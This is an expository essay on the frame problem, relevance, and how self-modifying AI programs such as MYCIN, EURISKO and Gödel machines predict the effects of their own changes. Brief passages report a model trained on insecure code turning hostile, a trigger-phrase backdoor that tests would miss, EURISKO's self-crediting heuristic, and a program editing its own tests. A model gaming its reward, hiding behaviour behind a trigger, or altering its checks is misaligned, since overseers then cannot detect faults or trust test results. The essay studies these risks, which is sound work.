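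- A **fluent** is anything that can differ between situations, such as where a person is or whether it is raining in a certain place.
- An **action** leads from one situation to another. The expression *result*(*p*, *a*, *s*) stands for the situation that comes about when person *p* carries out action *a* in situation *s*.

In one of their examples, a person wants to telephone somebody. The program's premises are that the caller has a telephone and a phone book, and that the other person is at home and listed in the book. It also has a rule that a caller who looks up a number then knows it, and another that dialing the number of someone at home leads to a conversation. The plan is to look up the number and dial it.

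The program cannot prove that looking up a number and dialing it will work. Its premises give the locations of the telephone and the other person before the caller opens the book, but the rule about dialing requires them to be there afterwards. No premise rules out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding that looking up a number changes neither fact. Such statements are called frame axioms.

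Suppose a program deals with 20 actions and 50 fluents, and each action changes two fluents. Of the 1,000 action-fluent pairs, 40 are changes, so the program needs frame axioms for the other 960. Each new action that changes two fluents requires another 48 axioms. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 fluents, the program would need almost 10 million. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, count a fact that stays true separately from one that stays false, which would double these figures.

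The name comes from a remedy McCarthy and Hayes suggested. A programmer would attach a group of fluents to a "frame" and state which of them an action changes, and the program would treat the rest as unchanged. Ordinary programming languages already work this way, since an instruction that changes one variable does not affect the others.

They also noticed that even the rules about change had too many exceptions to list. For example, someone may have torn the page out of the phone book, the caller may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order. They hoped to deal with both difficulties by letting a program conclude what *normally* happens, but warned that these ideas were very tentative.

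### The gun that unloaded itself

Classical logic cannot express "normally", because a new premise can never cancel an earlier conclusion. Moving an object does not normally change its color, but moving it into a pot of paint does. If a program has inferred that the color stayed the same, adding the fact about the paint cannot remove that conclusion. Around 1980, several researchers developed nonmonotonic logics, which allow new premises to cancel earlier conclusions. They hoped these logics would capture default reasoning, in which people assume that a case is typical unless they have evidence that it isn't.

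McCarthy's version, circumscription, needed only one general axiom about change: a fact that is true before an event stays true afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription then minimizes abnormalities by ruling out any account of what happened if another account requires only some of the same abnormalities.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a short story. A person is alive, someone loads a gun, time passes, and someone shoots the person. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills. Waiting is supposed to have no effect. The example became famous as the Yale shooting problem, after the university where they worked.

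The logic accepts two accounts of the story:

| | Intended account | Unintended account |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | Being alive does not survive the shot | Being loaded does not survive the wait |

Every account must contain at least one abnormality, because if the gun stays loaded, the shot kills the person, and that death is an abnormality. Each account in the table has exactly one, so neither is better by the logic's standard. The program may conclude only what is true in both, which is that the person ends up either alive or dead.

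People reach the intended account because they start at the beginning and assume at each step that nothing unusual happens. Someone who started at the end and assumed that the victim survived the shot could work backward to the other account. Nothing in circumscription favors either direction. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in Reiter's default logic and in a logic that McDermott had helped design. McDermott had earlier wanted to rename UNDERSTAND, and the paper called the claim that circumscription had solved the frame problem "wishful thinking."

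A logic can get the right answer here by preferring accounts in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, an approach Yoav Shoham developed. But this preference gives the wrong answer in Henry Kautz's example of a car that its owner parks in the morning and finds missing in the evening, because it implies that the car disappeared at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott objected more generally to repairing the logic for each type of problem. Someone who already knows which conclusions are right can write an axiom that produces them, but the real theory of reasoning is then in that person's choice of axiom.

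### Reiter's solution

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, returned to classical logic and did without default reasoning. He built on Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, published a year earlier, which uses axioms about what could have caused a change. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. Any other action therefore leaves the object in the robot's grip, so one such axiom replaces many frame axioms. Reiter showed how to produce such axioms mechanically from a list of each action's effects.

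The method works on one fluent at a time. Brachman and Levesque use the example of whether an object is broken. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken. If those are the only actions that matter, an object is broken after an action if and only if:

- the action was dropping it, and it is fragile;
- or the action was a bomb exploding next to it;
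- or it was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

Reiter called this a successor state axiom. For any fluent *F*, the general form is

*F*(*do*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *P*(*a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*s*) ∧ ¬*N*(*a*, *s*))

where *do*(*a*, *s*) is the situation after action *a*, *P* covers every way of making *F* true, and *N* covers every way of making it false. In words, a fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true before and the action did not make it false.

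The shooting story needs two of these axioms:

*Loaded*(*do*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = *load* ∨ *Loaded*(*s*)

*Alive*(*do*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *Alive*(*s*) ∧ ¬(*a* = *shoot* ∧ *Loaded*(*s*))

After the first action, the gun is loaded. It is still loaded after the wait, because the first axiom includes no way for it to become unloaded. The shot therefore meets the condition in the second axiom, and the person dies. The unintended account contradicts the first axiom, so only the intended one remains.

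The program with 20 actions and 50 fluents needs 50 successor state axioms instead of 960 frame axioms. Their length stays reasonable because the 40 changes are spread among them. The program also needs 20 axioms for when each action is possible, and some stating that actions with different names are different. Adding an action with two effects requires revising only two of the successor state axioms.

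All this assumes that the axioms include every cause of change. If somebody unloads the gun during the wait, a program with the two axioms above will still prove that the victim dies. To correct it, a person has to rewrite the axiom for *Loaded*, because just adding the new fact would produce a contradiction. Reiter's full title calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)". The basic method also requires each action to have a definite outcome, and it leaves out simultaneous actions and events that nobody has named. The assumption that the axioms are complete would be especially demanding for a program that had to list every effect of an edit to its own code.

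Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that fewer axioms do not always mean less reasoning. In his example, a man pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. To prove that the tea killed her, a program must first prove that she was still alive after he poured the milk. With Reiter's axioms, it has to carry each such fact through each action separately. If there were 50 fluents (facts that can change) and the program needed all of them after ten actions, it would need 500 steps, 480 of which would only confirm that something had not changed.

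Thielscher's remedy is to describe the whole state with a single expression, such as "the nephew is alive, the aunt is alive, and *z*", where *z* stands for whatever else is true. An action replaces the parts it affects and carries over the rest, including *z*, in one step. This works even if the program has incomplete information about the starting situation.

By 2015, logicians also had solutions that handled simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and indirect effects. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", and the philosopher William Seager describes this as the general view. The solutions are symbolic, like the programs that had the problem. The technical frame problem was therefore a serious fault in a notation, which researchers corrected with a better notation.

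### Three robots and a bomb

By then, philosophers had been using "frame problem" to mean something much broader. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces this broader problem with a story about three robots. Each learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb.

The robot R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon, and R1 has this fact in its memory but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon will not change the color of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers next build R2D1 to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. R2D1 is still adding items to its list of things to ignore when its bomb explodes.

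Reiter's and Thielscher's methods help with some of this. An axiom can state that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, which would have saved R1. A program that leaves unaffected facts alone does not need to prove anything about the walls. But the wheels' turning is a real effect of the action, so no solution to the problem of *non-effects* will make a program skip it. R1D1 needed a way to tell that the bomb's movement mattered and the wheels' turning did not.

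Dennett thought people solve this kind of problem constantly without noticing. Someone who makes a sandwich at midnight relies on knowing that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that opening the refrigerator won't cause a nuclear explosion. People know too many such facts to check them all before acting, and a creature that needed a million years to find the right ones would not be intelligent.

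The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no boundary drawn in advance could solve the problem, because any fact might turn out to be relevant to any other. He compared it to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Relevance also depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed. A designer could write rules for recognizing each context, but Dreyfus thought this led to another endless regress, because a program could recognize each context only within a broader one.

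Fodor also questioned the idea that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so switching it off changes every particle in the universe from a fridgeon to a non-fridgeon. A single axiom can express this change, so it poses no logical difficulty. But the example shows that the assumption of little change holds only if the concepts are chosen sensibly, and in these programs people had chosen them. A program that invented its own concepts, as AM did, would also have to avoid inventing ones like "fridgeon".

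### Had the philosophers changed the subject?

Hayes thought they had. He and McCarthy had named a difficulty in using logic to describe change, and in 1987 he published a chapter on what the frame problem is and isn't. Dennett apologized for taking over the name and adopted Hayes's phrase "the whole pudding" for the broader problem. But he suspected that solutions to the narrow problem might just move the difficulty elsewhere.

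In a chapter of the same book, "We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem", McDermott argued that working programs had never had much trouble with the frame problem because they used what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. When something changes, the program updates the records of what changed and leaves the rest alone. STRIPS, a planning program from the early 1970s, gave each action a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and it kept all other facts without proving that they were still true.

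The strategy is fast, but a program that uses it can miss indirect effects. If a robot moves a cup with a spoon in it and updates only the cup's position, its record of the spoon will be wrong. McDermott answered that people also overlook consequences of their actions, much as Papert had replied to Dreyfus's horse race. Fodor responded that human fallibility does not explain which consequences people notice and which they miss. People usually notice the bomb, and a designer needs to know how.

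Hayes and McDermott were right that this was a different problem, and solving the logical one does not settle it. But the new problem still matters. A search engine can almost instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, as the encyclopedia notes, but somebody first has to realize that they are worth searching for.

Only the problem of relevance can support the claim that the architecture was at fault, and its proponents disagreed about what was wrong. Dreyfus blamed the use of explicit representations of the world. Nancy Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, argues that he concluded too hastily that AI must give them up. Fodor thought relevance was a basic obstacle to explaining human thought as computation, which would affect far more than expert systems. Dennett considered it everyone's problem and credited AI with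 discovering it. None of them proved that rules for relevance were impossible, but nobody wrote a set that worked outside a narrow subject. Cyc had millions of assertions and still had trouble searching them for the few that were relevant.

### Relevance in language models

Language models handle relevance without such rules. To choose the next word, a model compares its current position in the text with all the earlier ones and gives each a weight that depends on what it learned in training. For a text of 100,000 words, one full set of comparisons covers about 5 billion pairs, and the model makes many sets. In a sense it checks everything, but each check is a small piece of arithmetic rather than a proof, so the hardware can do billions in well under a second. R1D1 ran out of time because its checks were slow and it made them one by one.

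This counts against the idea that computation cannot handle open-ended relevance at all, and it fits Dreyfus's narrower criticism of handwritten rules. A model given Dennett's story can easily identify that the bomb is on the wagon, but this is a poor test because the story is so well known.

In 2025, experiments by Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that this sense of relevance was unreliable. They added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, and one of these, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, by itself more than doubled a model's chance of answering wrongly. The remark might briefly puzzle a person but probably wouldn't change their calculation.

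Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested the opposite failure, in which a model overlooks something that matters. They hid a sentence in a long text, such as one saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no important words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of such questions correctly with short texts, but only 69.7 percent when the text was about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy.

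Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are out of date. The results suggest that a learned sense of relevance gets worse as the amount of material grows, which was Fodor's concern, but only gradually, whereas R2D1 failed completely.

However, a model can compare only the material in its input. A large software project or a company's records may not fit, so the model has to select which files to open and what to search for. This raises the question about bananas and mandolins again, and a fact in a file the model never opens cannot affect its answer.

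## Can a program predict what a change to itself leaves untouched?

A program that edits its own rules can read all of them, so predicting the consequences of its actions should be easier than it was for Dennett's robots. It still has to determine which of its other behaviors an edit will change. Human programmers have the same trouble when they fix one bug and cause another.

### Which other patients does a new rule affect?

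In Davis's demonstration of TEIRESIAS, the expert added Rule 383, which concludes that an organism's family is Enterobacteriaceae if the patient has primary bacteremia, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the organism entered through the gastrointestinal tract. For the demonstration's patient, the expert added it to stop Rule 184, which suggests *Pseudomonas* only while the family is unknown.

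The effect on another patient depends on the case:

- If Rule 383 fails, the diagnosis will normally stay the same, although MYCIN may ask new questions to test the rule.
- If Rule 383 succeeds and another rule had already established the family, MYCIN just becomes more certain of it.
- If Rule 383 succeeds and the family was previously unknown, Rule 184 stops working and any rules that need to know the family can start.

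The third case is dangerous if the patient actually has *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN chooses drugs to treat the organisms on its list, so if *Pseudomonas* is no longer on it, the patient may get the wrong antibiotic.

The published version of Rule 383 also has no clause about the organism's shape or gram stain. Enterobacteriaceae are gram-negative rods, but the rule would apply equally to a round, gram-positive organism that had reached the blood from the gut. Other rules might outweigh the mistake. The test patient had a gram-negative rod, so rerunning that case could not reveal the problem.

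Trying every kind of patient would take too long. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a patient, there are about a million possible combinations, and a rule that requires three of those facts applies to about 131,000 of them. A program can narrow the search by reading the rules. It starts with the rules that mention the organism's family, then finds the rules that mention any of their possible conclusions, and so on. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a program called CHECK that charted such dependencies. Such a chart shows which conclusions might change, but not for which patients or whether the new answers are better.

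Davis said he had "considered only briefly" how changing a rule affects the rest of the knowledge base, which he called a difficult problem. One can occasionally calculate what a new rule will do to a particular consultation, but so rarely that he found it less work to run the consultation again. Uncertain evidence made the problem harder. Two rules can give evidence for different organisms without contradicting each other, so it was unclear what should count as an inconsistency.

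### Checking rules against one another

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, avoided this last difficulty by working on a program without uncertain evidence. ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatments, and everything it concluded was definite. Their checker collected the rules that decided the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one type of chemotherapy. It then made a table of every combination of the conditions in those rules and looked for four faults:

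| Fault | What it means | Is it always an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules apply in the same situation and give different results | Yes |
| Redundancy | Two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result | No, but someone may later change one and forget the other |
| Subsumption | Two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions | No, because the expert may have intended the overlap |
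| Missing rule | No rule covers a situation | No, because the situation may be impossible, such as an alcoholic infant |

Redundancy would do more harm in MYCIN, because the program would count the same evidence twice. MYCIN combined two supporting rules of strengths *a* and *b* into *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so duplicating a rule of strength .8 would raise the certainty of its conclusion from .8 to .96.

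In one example, someone had added one rule about the dose of the drug Cytoxan and deleted another. The dose depended on three yes-or-no conditions, which made eight combinations: whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. The checker found two rules that gave the same dose for one combination, two that gave different doses for another, and two combinations with no rule.

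The checker could check only the rules affected by a recent change. It needed no patient records, so the team could use it before ONCOCIN was ready to run. It found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions, which led the team to notice that several yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single condition.

However, this method would have missed the interaction between Rules 383 and 184, even if MYCIN's conclusions had all been certain. Rule 383 determines an organism's family and Rule 184 its identity, so they belong in separate tables. The new rule can change a diagnosis even if neither table contains a fault. Dividing the rules this way keeps the tables small, but it misses effects that pass from one table to another.

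### What EURISKO's control code relied on

EURISKO's edits to its own control code "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat blamed on the program's poor grasp of programming and learning. This code had three nested loops, which chose a topic, a task within the topic and a heuristic for the task. Lenat does not describe the individual bugs, but the procedure for choosing a task shows how easily an edit could cause one.

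EURISKO kept its tasks in order of their ratings, which could become out of date. Suppose the top three tasks have ratings of 700, 650 and 600. EURISKO reassesses the top task and lowers its rating to 620, which puts it in second place. It then reassesses the new top task and lowers its rating from 650 to 640. That is still the highest rating, so EURISKO starts that task without reassessing the third one.

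This shortcut is safe only if a task's rating never rises while the task waits. Lenat noticed that a task's reasons often became stale but new reasons rarely appeared at this stage, so ratings almost always stayed the same or fell. He called this the "half-frame problem" because changes went in only one direction. If the third task's rating had risen to 800, EURISKO would have missed the best task.

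The shortcut therefore depends on how the heuristics rate tasks, but the code for choosing a task does not mention this. An edit that made the heuristics find new reasons more often could cause EURISKO to choose badly, even if the code for choosing a task had not changed. To predict this, EURISKO would have needed information about why the shortcut worked.

EURISKO was better at detecting problems after they had started. It recorded how long each function normally took, so it could detect a possible infinite loop. It also compared how long each heuristic's quick relevance check took with the time for its more careful one. If the quick check took longer, something was wrong, and EURISKO found and corrected many such cases among the heuristics it had created. But some edits could do damage before the program could respond. One new heuristic was a rule that all heuristics created by the program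 were terrible and should be eliminated, and fortunately it was one of the first that EURISKO selected for elimination.

EURISKO also discovered that the LISP function NCONC could replace a slower one, APPEND. Both join two lists. APPEND copies the first list and attaches the second to the copy, whereas NCONC attaches the second list to the original. If *x* is the list (a b) and *y* is (c d), both functions return (a b c d), but after NCONC, *x* itself is also (a b c d). Any other part of the program that uses *x* will then get the longer list. Lenat described such replacements as fast but sometimes hazardous.

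### Stating what must stay the same

One way to prevent such surprises is to specify what a piece of code must leave unchanged, but this is hard to do. Suppose the specification for a routine that deletes a rule requires only that the rule is in the knowledge base beforehand and gone afterward. A routine that empties the whole knowledge base would satisfy it. Adding "and nothing else changes" is too strict, because the program may also need to update a count of its rules or, in TEIRESIAS, its rule models.

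In 1995 Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter adapted Reiter's solution to the original frame problem for this purpose. For each kind of data, a programmer states everything that could have changed it. For example, a rule can disappear from the knowledge base only if someone asked the program to delete that rule. The routine that empties the knowledge base violates this statement, but one that updates the rule count does not.

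This takes far fewer statements than listing everything that each routine leaves alone. But somebody has to revise the statements whenever a new routine is allowed to change old data, and a program that writes new routines for itself will need such revisions often. A person or another program also has to verify that the code obeys the specification.

### The frame rule

Separation logic, developed around 2000, is a way to prove that code leaves parts of memory unchanged. The logic's central rule is named after the frame problem, according to Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction*.

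The notation {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if *P* is true before the code *C* runs, then *Q* is true when it finishes. The frame rule is:

from {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, infer {*P* \* *R*} *C* {*Q* \* *R*}

The star means that the two statements describe separate parts of memory. *R* can describe any memory that *C* does not use, provided *C* does not change any variables that *R* mentions.

For example, suppose the cells at addresses *x* and *y* both hold 3, and the code then stores 5 in the cell at *x*. The cell at *y* will still hold 3 unless *x* and *y* are the same address, in which case it will hold 5. An ordinary "and" allows them to be the same address, whereas the star rules this out. A programmer who has proved what the code does at *x* can therefore add a statement about a million other cells without proving anything more about the code.

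The rule also shows where NCONC is dangerous. NCONC changes the first list, so *P* must include that list. If another part of the program relies on the list staying the same, that assumption cannot go in *R*, and the proof fails where the bug would occur.

If a program rewrites *C* in its own code and the new version still satisfies {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, proofs about the rest of the program that relied on this specification remain valid. O'Hearn (2019) explains that separation logic works on large programs because each proof can cover only the resources that one component uses, called its footprint.

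Infer, a tool used at Facebook, automates much of this. It works out what memory a piece of code needs and what the analysis can ignore. Facebook's programmers made thousands of changes a day to millions of lines of code, according to the course notes *Software Specification*. Infer could analyze each change without reanalyzing the whole program and reported new faults during code review.

Infer looks mainly for particular types of error, such as code that tries to use missing data. It does not check whether a program still gives good advice. Its analysis is also approximate, because no procedure can determine for every program which parts of memory that program will use, so it can miss some faults and report others that do not exist.

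The frame rule is of limited help with MYCIN because the rules share so much data. Adding Rule 383 doesn't change the text of Rule 184, but Rule 383 writes the organism's family into the patient's record, where Rule 184 reads it. A proof about what Rule 184 will conclude has to take the family into account, so it no longer holds after the change. Programmers can reduce this problem by giving each part of a program its own data and limiting what the parts share. But MYCIN's rules share data so that each can build on the others' conclusions.

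### Changing only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that would change any part of itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. The Gödel machine starts with ordinary code for its task and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the rewards it should maximize. When it has a candidate replacement for its code, it tries to prove that:

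*expected reward if it switches now* > *expected reward if it keeps running the current code*

If the machine finds the proof, it switches to the new code, which may replace the part that searches for proofs. Keeping the current code includes continuing to look for better changes, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better change would not be worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls the change globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial method of searching for proofs. A more permissive version uses ≥ instead of >, so the machine accepts any change it can prove is no worse than keeping the current code.

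The machine only has to prove that the total effect of a change is good, not list everything the change leaves alone. Sometimes this is fairly easy. If a change doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes very little time to make, the machine may be able to prove that it is worthwhile without calculating the expected reward with or without it. Proving that a new medical rule will benefit patients would be much harder, because the machine would need accurate axioms about infections, drugs and patients.

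Even simple proofs could take a very long time to find. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives shorter ones a larger share of its time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 15 instructions gets a share of 10⁻¹⁵. If that program would need 1,000 steps to produce the right proof, the search takes about 10¹⁸ steps, or 32 years at a billion steps per second. With 20 instructions, it takes about 3 million years. Schmidhuber proved that this search is optimal apart from a constant factor, but that factor is 10¹⁵ or 10²⁰ in these examples. The machine could speed up its own search, but it would first have to find a proof that the faster version was worthwhile.

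Some good changes are also impossible for the Gödel machine to make. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if it is powerful enough for arithmetic and a program can list the axioms. If one of those unprovable statements is that a change would be an improvement, the machine has to ignore the change.

A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no general procedure can determine whether an edit changes a program's answers. Suppose a program answers "no" to every number *n*. Someone edits it so that it runs another program, *X*, for *n* steps and answers "yes" if *X* has finished by then. The edited program gives a different answer for some number if and only if *X* eventually finishes. A procedure that could always detect whether the answers had changed could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved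 in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

Schmidhuber replies that people cannot prove the unprovable improvements either, and that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many inputs, while a real machine meets only finitely many events in its lifetime. This is a good reply to the claim that undecidability makes self-improvement impossible. A program like MYCIN, which has a limited set of possible answers about each patient, could in principle check every combination of answers. In practice there would be too many combinations to check, and the program would reach that limit long before undecidability mattered.

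A more serious problem is that the proof is only as good as the definition of reward. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic did increase the worth the program assigned to it. If that worth had been the reward, a Gödel machine could have proved that adopting the heuristic was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's proposal, dropped the proof requirement and relied on test scores.

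### How much can tests show?

The simplest alternative is regression testing, which means rerunning cases with known correct answers after a change. EMYCIN, the reusable version of MYCIN without its medical rules, could store the correct results of a consultation, compare them with the results after a change and explain the differences. This requires no axioms about medicine, and it can detect effects that nobody thought to mention in a specification.

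If a change gives wrong answers in a fraction *f* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

With 300 tests, a change that spoils 1 percent of cases will go undetected about 5 percent of the time. If it spoils 0.1 percent, it will go undetected 74 percent of the time. Suwa and colleagues likewise wrote that even hundreds of test runs could rarely guarantee a fault-free knowledge base. Stored cases are also seldom a random sample, since people tend to keep the ones that caused trouble before.

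These risks accumulate in a program that keeps changing itself. If it accepts 1,000 changes, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that the tests missed, it will have about ten hidden faults. Later changes may depend on these faults, making them harder to remove. A programmer who makes a few changes a week has more opportunity to notice that something is wrong.

A proof covers every case, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. Tests complement proofs because they run the whole program, including interactions like the one between Rules 383 and 184, although they cover few cases.

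### Training changes almost everything at once

A learned model has no separate rules to compare. Training usually changes most of its weights, if only slightly, so nothing like the frame rule applies.

Mathematics does allow a limited prediction. If a model takes a small training step on one example, its error on a different question changes by approximately

−*step size* × (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

where *g*₁ is the gradient for the training example and *g*₂ is the gradient for the other question. The dot means that each number in the first gradient multiplies the matching number in the second, and the results are added up. For a model with two weights, let *g*₁ be (2, 0). If *g*₂ is (0, 3), the product is 0 and the step leaves the error on the other question almost unchanged. If *g*₂ is (−1, 3), the product is −2, so with a step size of 0.1 the error rises by about 0.2.

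There is no comparable prediction for edits to a program's text. But prediction from gradients works only for questions that somebody thought to check, and it becomes unreliable over thousands of steps because the gradients change.

Such checks can miss effects like the one Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025, when a model they trained on insecure code gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the hostility. The model seems to have learned something general about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

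In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave hostile answers almost only when the phrase was present. A large set of regression tests without that phrase would have found almost nothing wrong. Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that could predict whether a model would become misaligned in this way. This suggests that looking inside a model may reveal effects that ordinary tests miss, at least once researchers know what to look for.

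Although training on a few thousand examples of bad code can affect a model's attitude to humanity, training that developers hope will have a broad effect can turn out to have a narrow one. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in an update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Researchers can partly explain both results, but they cannot yet reliably predict how far the effects of a particular round of training will spread.

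This is a serious obstacle for a model that trains its successor. It can choose examples that improve a skill and confirm that the skill has improved, but it can't tell from the examples what else will change. It may also need to preserve qualities that are much harder to test than the skill.

### Does self-change make the frame problem easier?

A program probably doesn't need to predict the effects of a single change to itself, because it can test the change first. It can edit a copy of itself, run the copy on old cases and delete it if the results are bad, and it can do this thousands of times. Dennett's robot could not pull the wagon out of the room, see the bomb explode and then try something else. EURISKO's best correction of a bad edit, the rule against replacing AND with OR, came from trying the edit and recording the result. A learned model's developers can also keep the old weights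 and return to them.

This advantage depends on having something reliable to compare the copy with. Testing a new version of MYCIN on old cases can reveal that it no longer treats meningitis correctly, but not whether it gives good advice on a disease that no earlier version could diagnose. As a program gains abilities, its old tests cover less of its behavior, so someone has to supply new ones. If the program writes them itself, an error in its knowledge may affect both the change and the test.

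The program may also be able to edit the tests or the code that runs them. Lenat prevented EURISKO's heuristics from changing a small amount of its code, so he did not need to predict the effect of each edit on that code. However, a program cannot improve code protected in this way or correct any mistakes in it.

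## Did the programs' symbols mean anything to the programs?

MYCIN's symbols did not have to mean anything to MYCIN, because the doctor connected them with the bacteria in the patient. A program meant to improve itself without people has nobody to do this, so its symbols for rules, tests and success need some other link to the things they stand for.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and questions in Chinese. He looks up which characters to copy out in response to which shapes, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He still has no idea what the story is about. A computer running a program does only what Searle does in the room, so he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

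Many critics replied that the person is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. His answer is not decisive, because a program he ran in his head might understand things he didn't.

Other critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera. Searle answered that the camera would just send more symbols into the room. He also pointed out that these critics had conceded that handling symbols is not enough by itself.

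### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad built on this argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to people. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) makes the comparison with a book, whose words mean nothing to the book itself. Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle's objection also covers neural networks, while Harnad's covers only symbolic programs, and that Harnad thought his problem could be solved.

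Harnad thought symbolic programs were in the position of a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Someone who already knew another language might eventually decipher the characters, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but a person with no first language would have nothing to start from.

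Only some words need their own connection to the world. In 2016, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks in which each word is linked to the words it helps define. They found that about 1 percent of the words could be enough to define all the rest, directly or through a chain of definitions. A learner would have to get the meanings of those words, about 500 in a dictionary of 50,000, from something other than definitions.

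Harnad proposed that symbols get their meanings from the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two kinds of nonsymbolic representation he had in mind. An iconic representation resembles what reaches the senses, such as the pattern a horse casts on the retina, and lets a system judge how much two inputs differ. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish one category from others, so the system can identify a horse as a horse. The category's name is then an elementary symbol. The system can combine such symbols, so someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" could recognize a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

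Harnad expected neural networks to learn categories and a symbolic program to combine the names of those categories. If he was right, purely symbolic programs were wrong in kind, but they could become part of a working system.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposed solutions to the symbol grounding problem in 2005 and concluded that all of them had failed. They argued that each one implicitly assumed some of the meaning it was supposed to explain. For example, if people train a network on pictures they have labelled as horses, they have supplied the category themselves.

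Luc Steels declared in 2008 that Harnad's symbol grounding problem had been solved. In his experiments, pairs of software agents looked at colored shapes through cameras. One agent chose a shape, found a feature that distinguished it and produced a word for that feature, and the other had to guess the shape. The agents strengthened words that led to correct guesses, until they shared a vocabulary that no person had given them. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) instead calls the problem ill-posed, because it assumes the kind of designed symbol system that caused the problem in the first place.

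Even a reliable link between a word and a shape may not give the word meaning. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) distinguishes the physical reference that Harnad sought from the wider problem of how anything can be about something else, and finds that none of the proposals really solves the wider problem. A self-improving program may not need to solve it either, but its symbols do need to follow the facts closely enough for the program to detect its errors.

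### Symbols for the program's own parts

The facts are much closer when a program's symbols stand for things inside the same computer. Richard Weyhrauch made use of this at Stanford in FOL, a program for constructing logical proofs that he described in 1980. Suppose FOL has to prove that 200 + 300 = 500 from two axioms, where *next*(*y*) is the number after *y*:

*x* + 0 = *x*
*x* + *next*(*y*) = *next*(*x* + *y*)

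It has to use the second axiom 300 times and the first one once. Weyhrauch's alternative, semantic attachment, let a user link the plus sign to the computer's own addition routine and the numerals to the numbers it worked with. FOL could then get the answer by running the routine.

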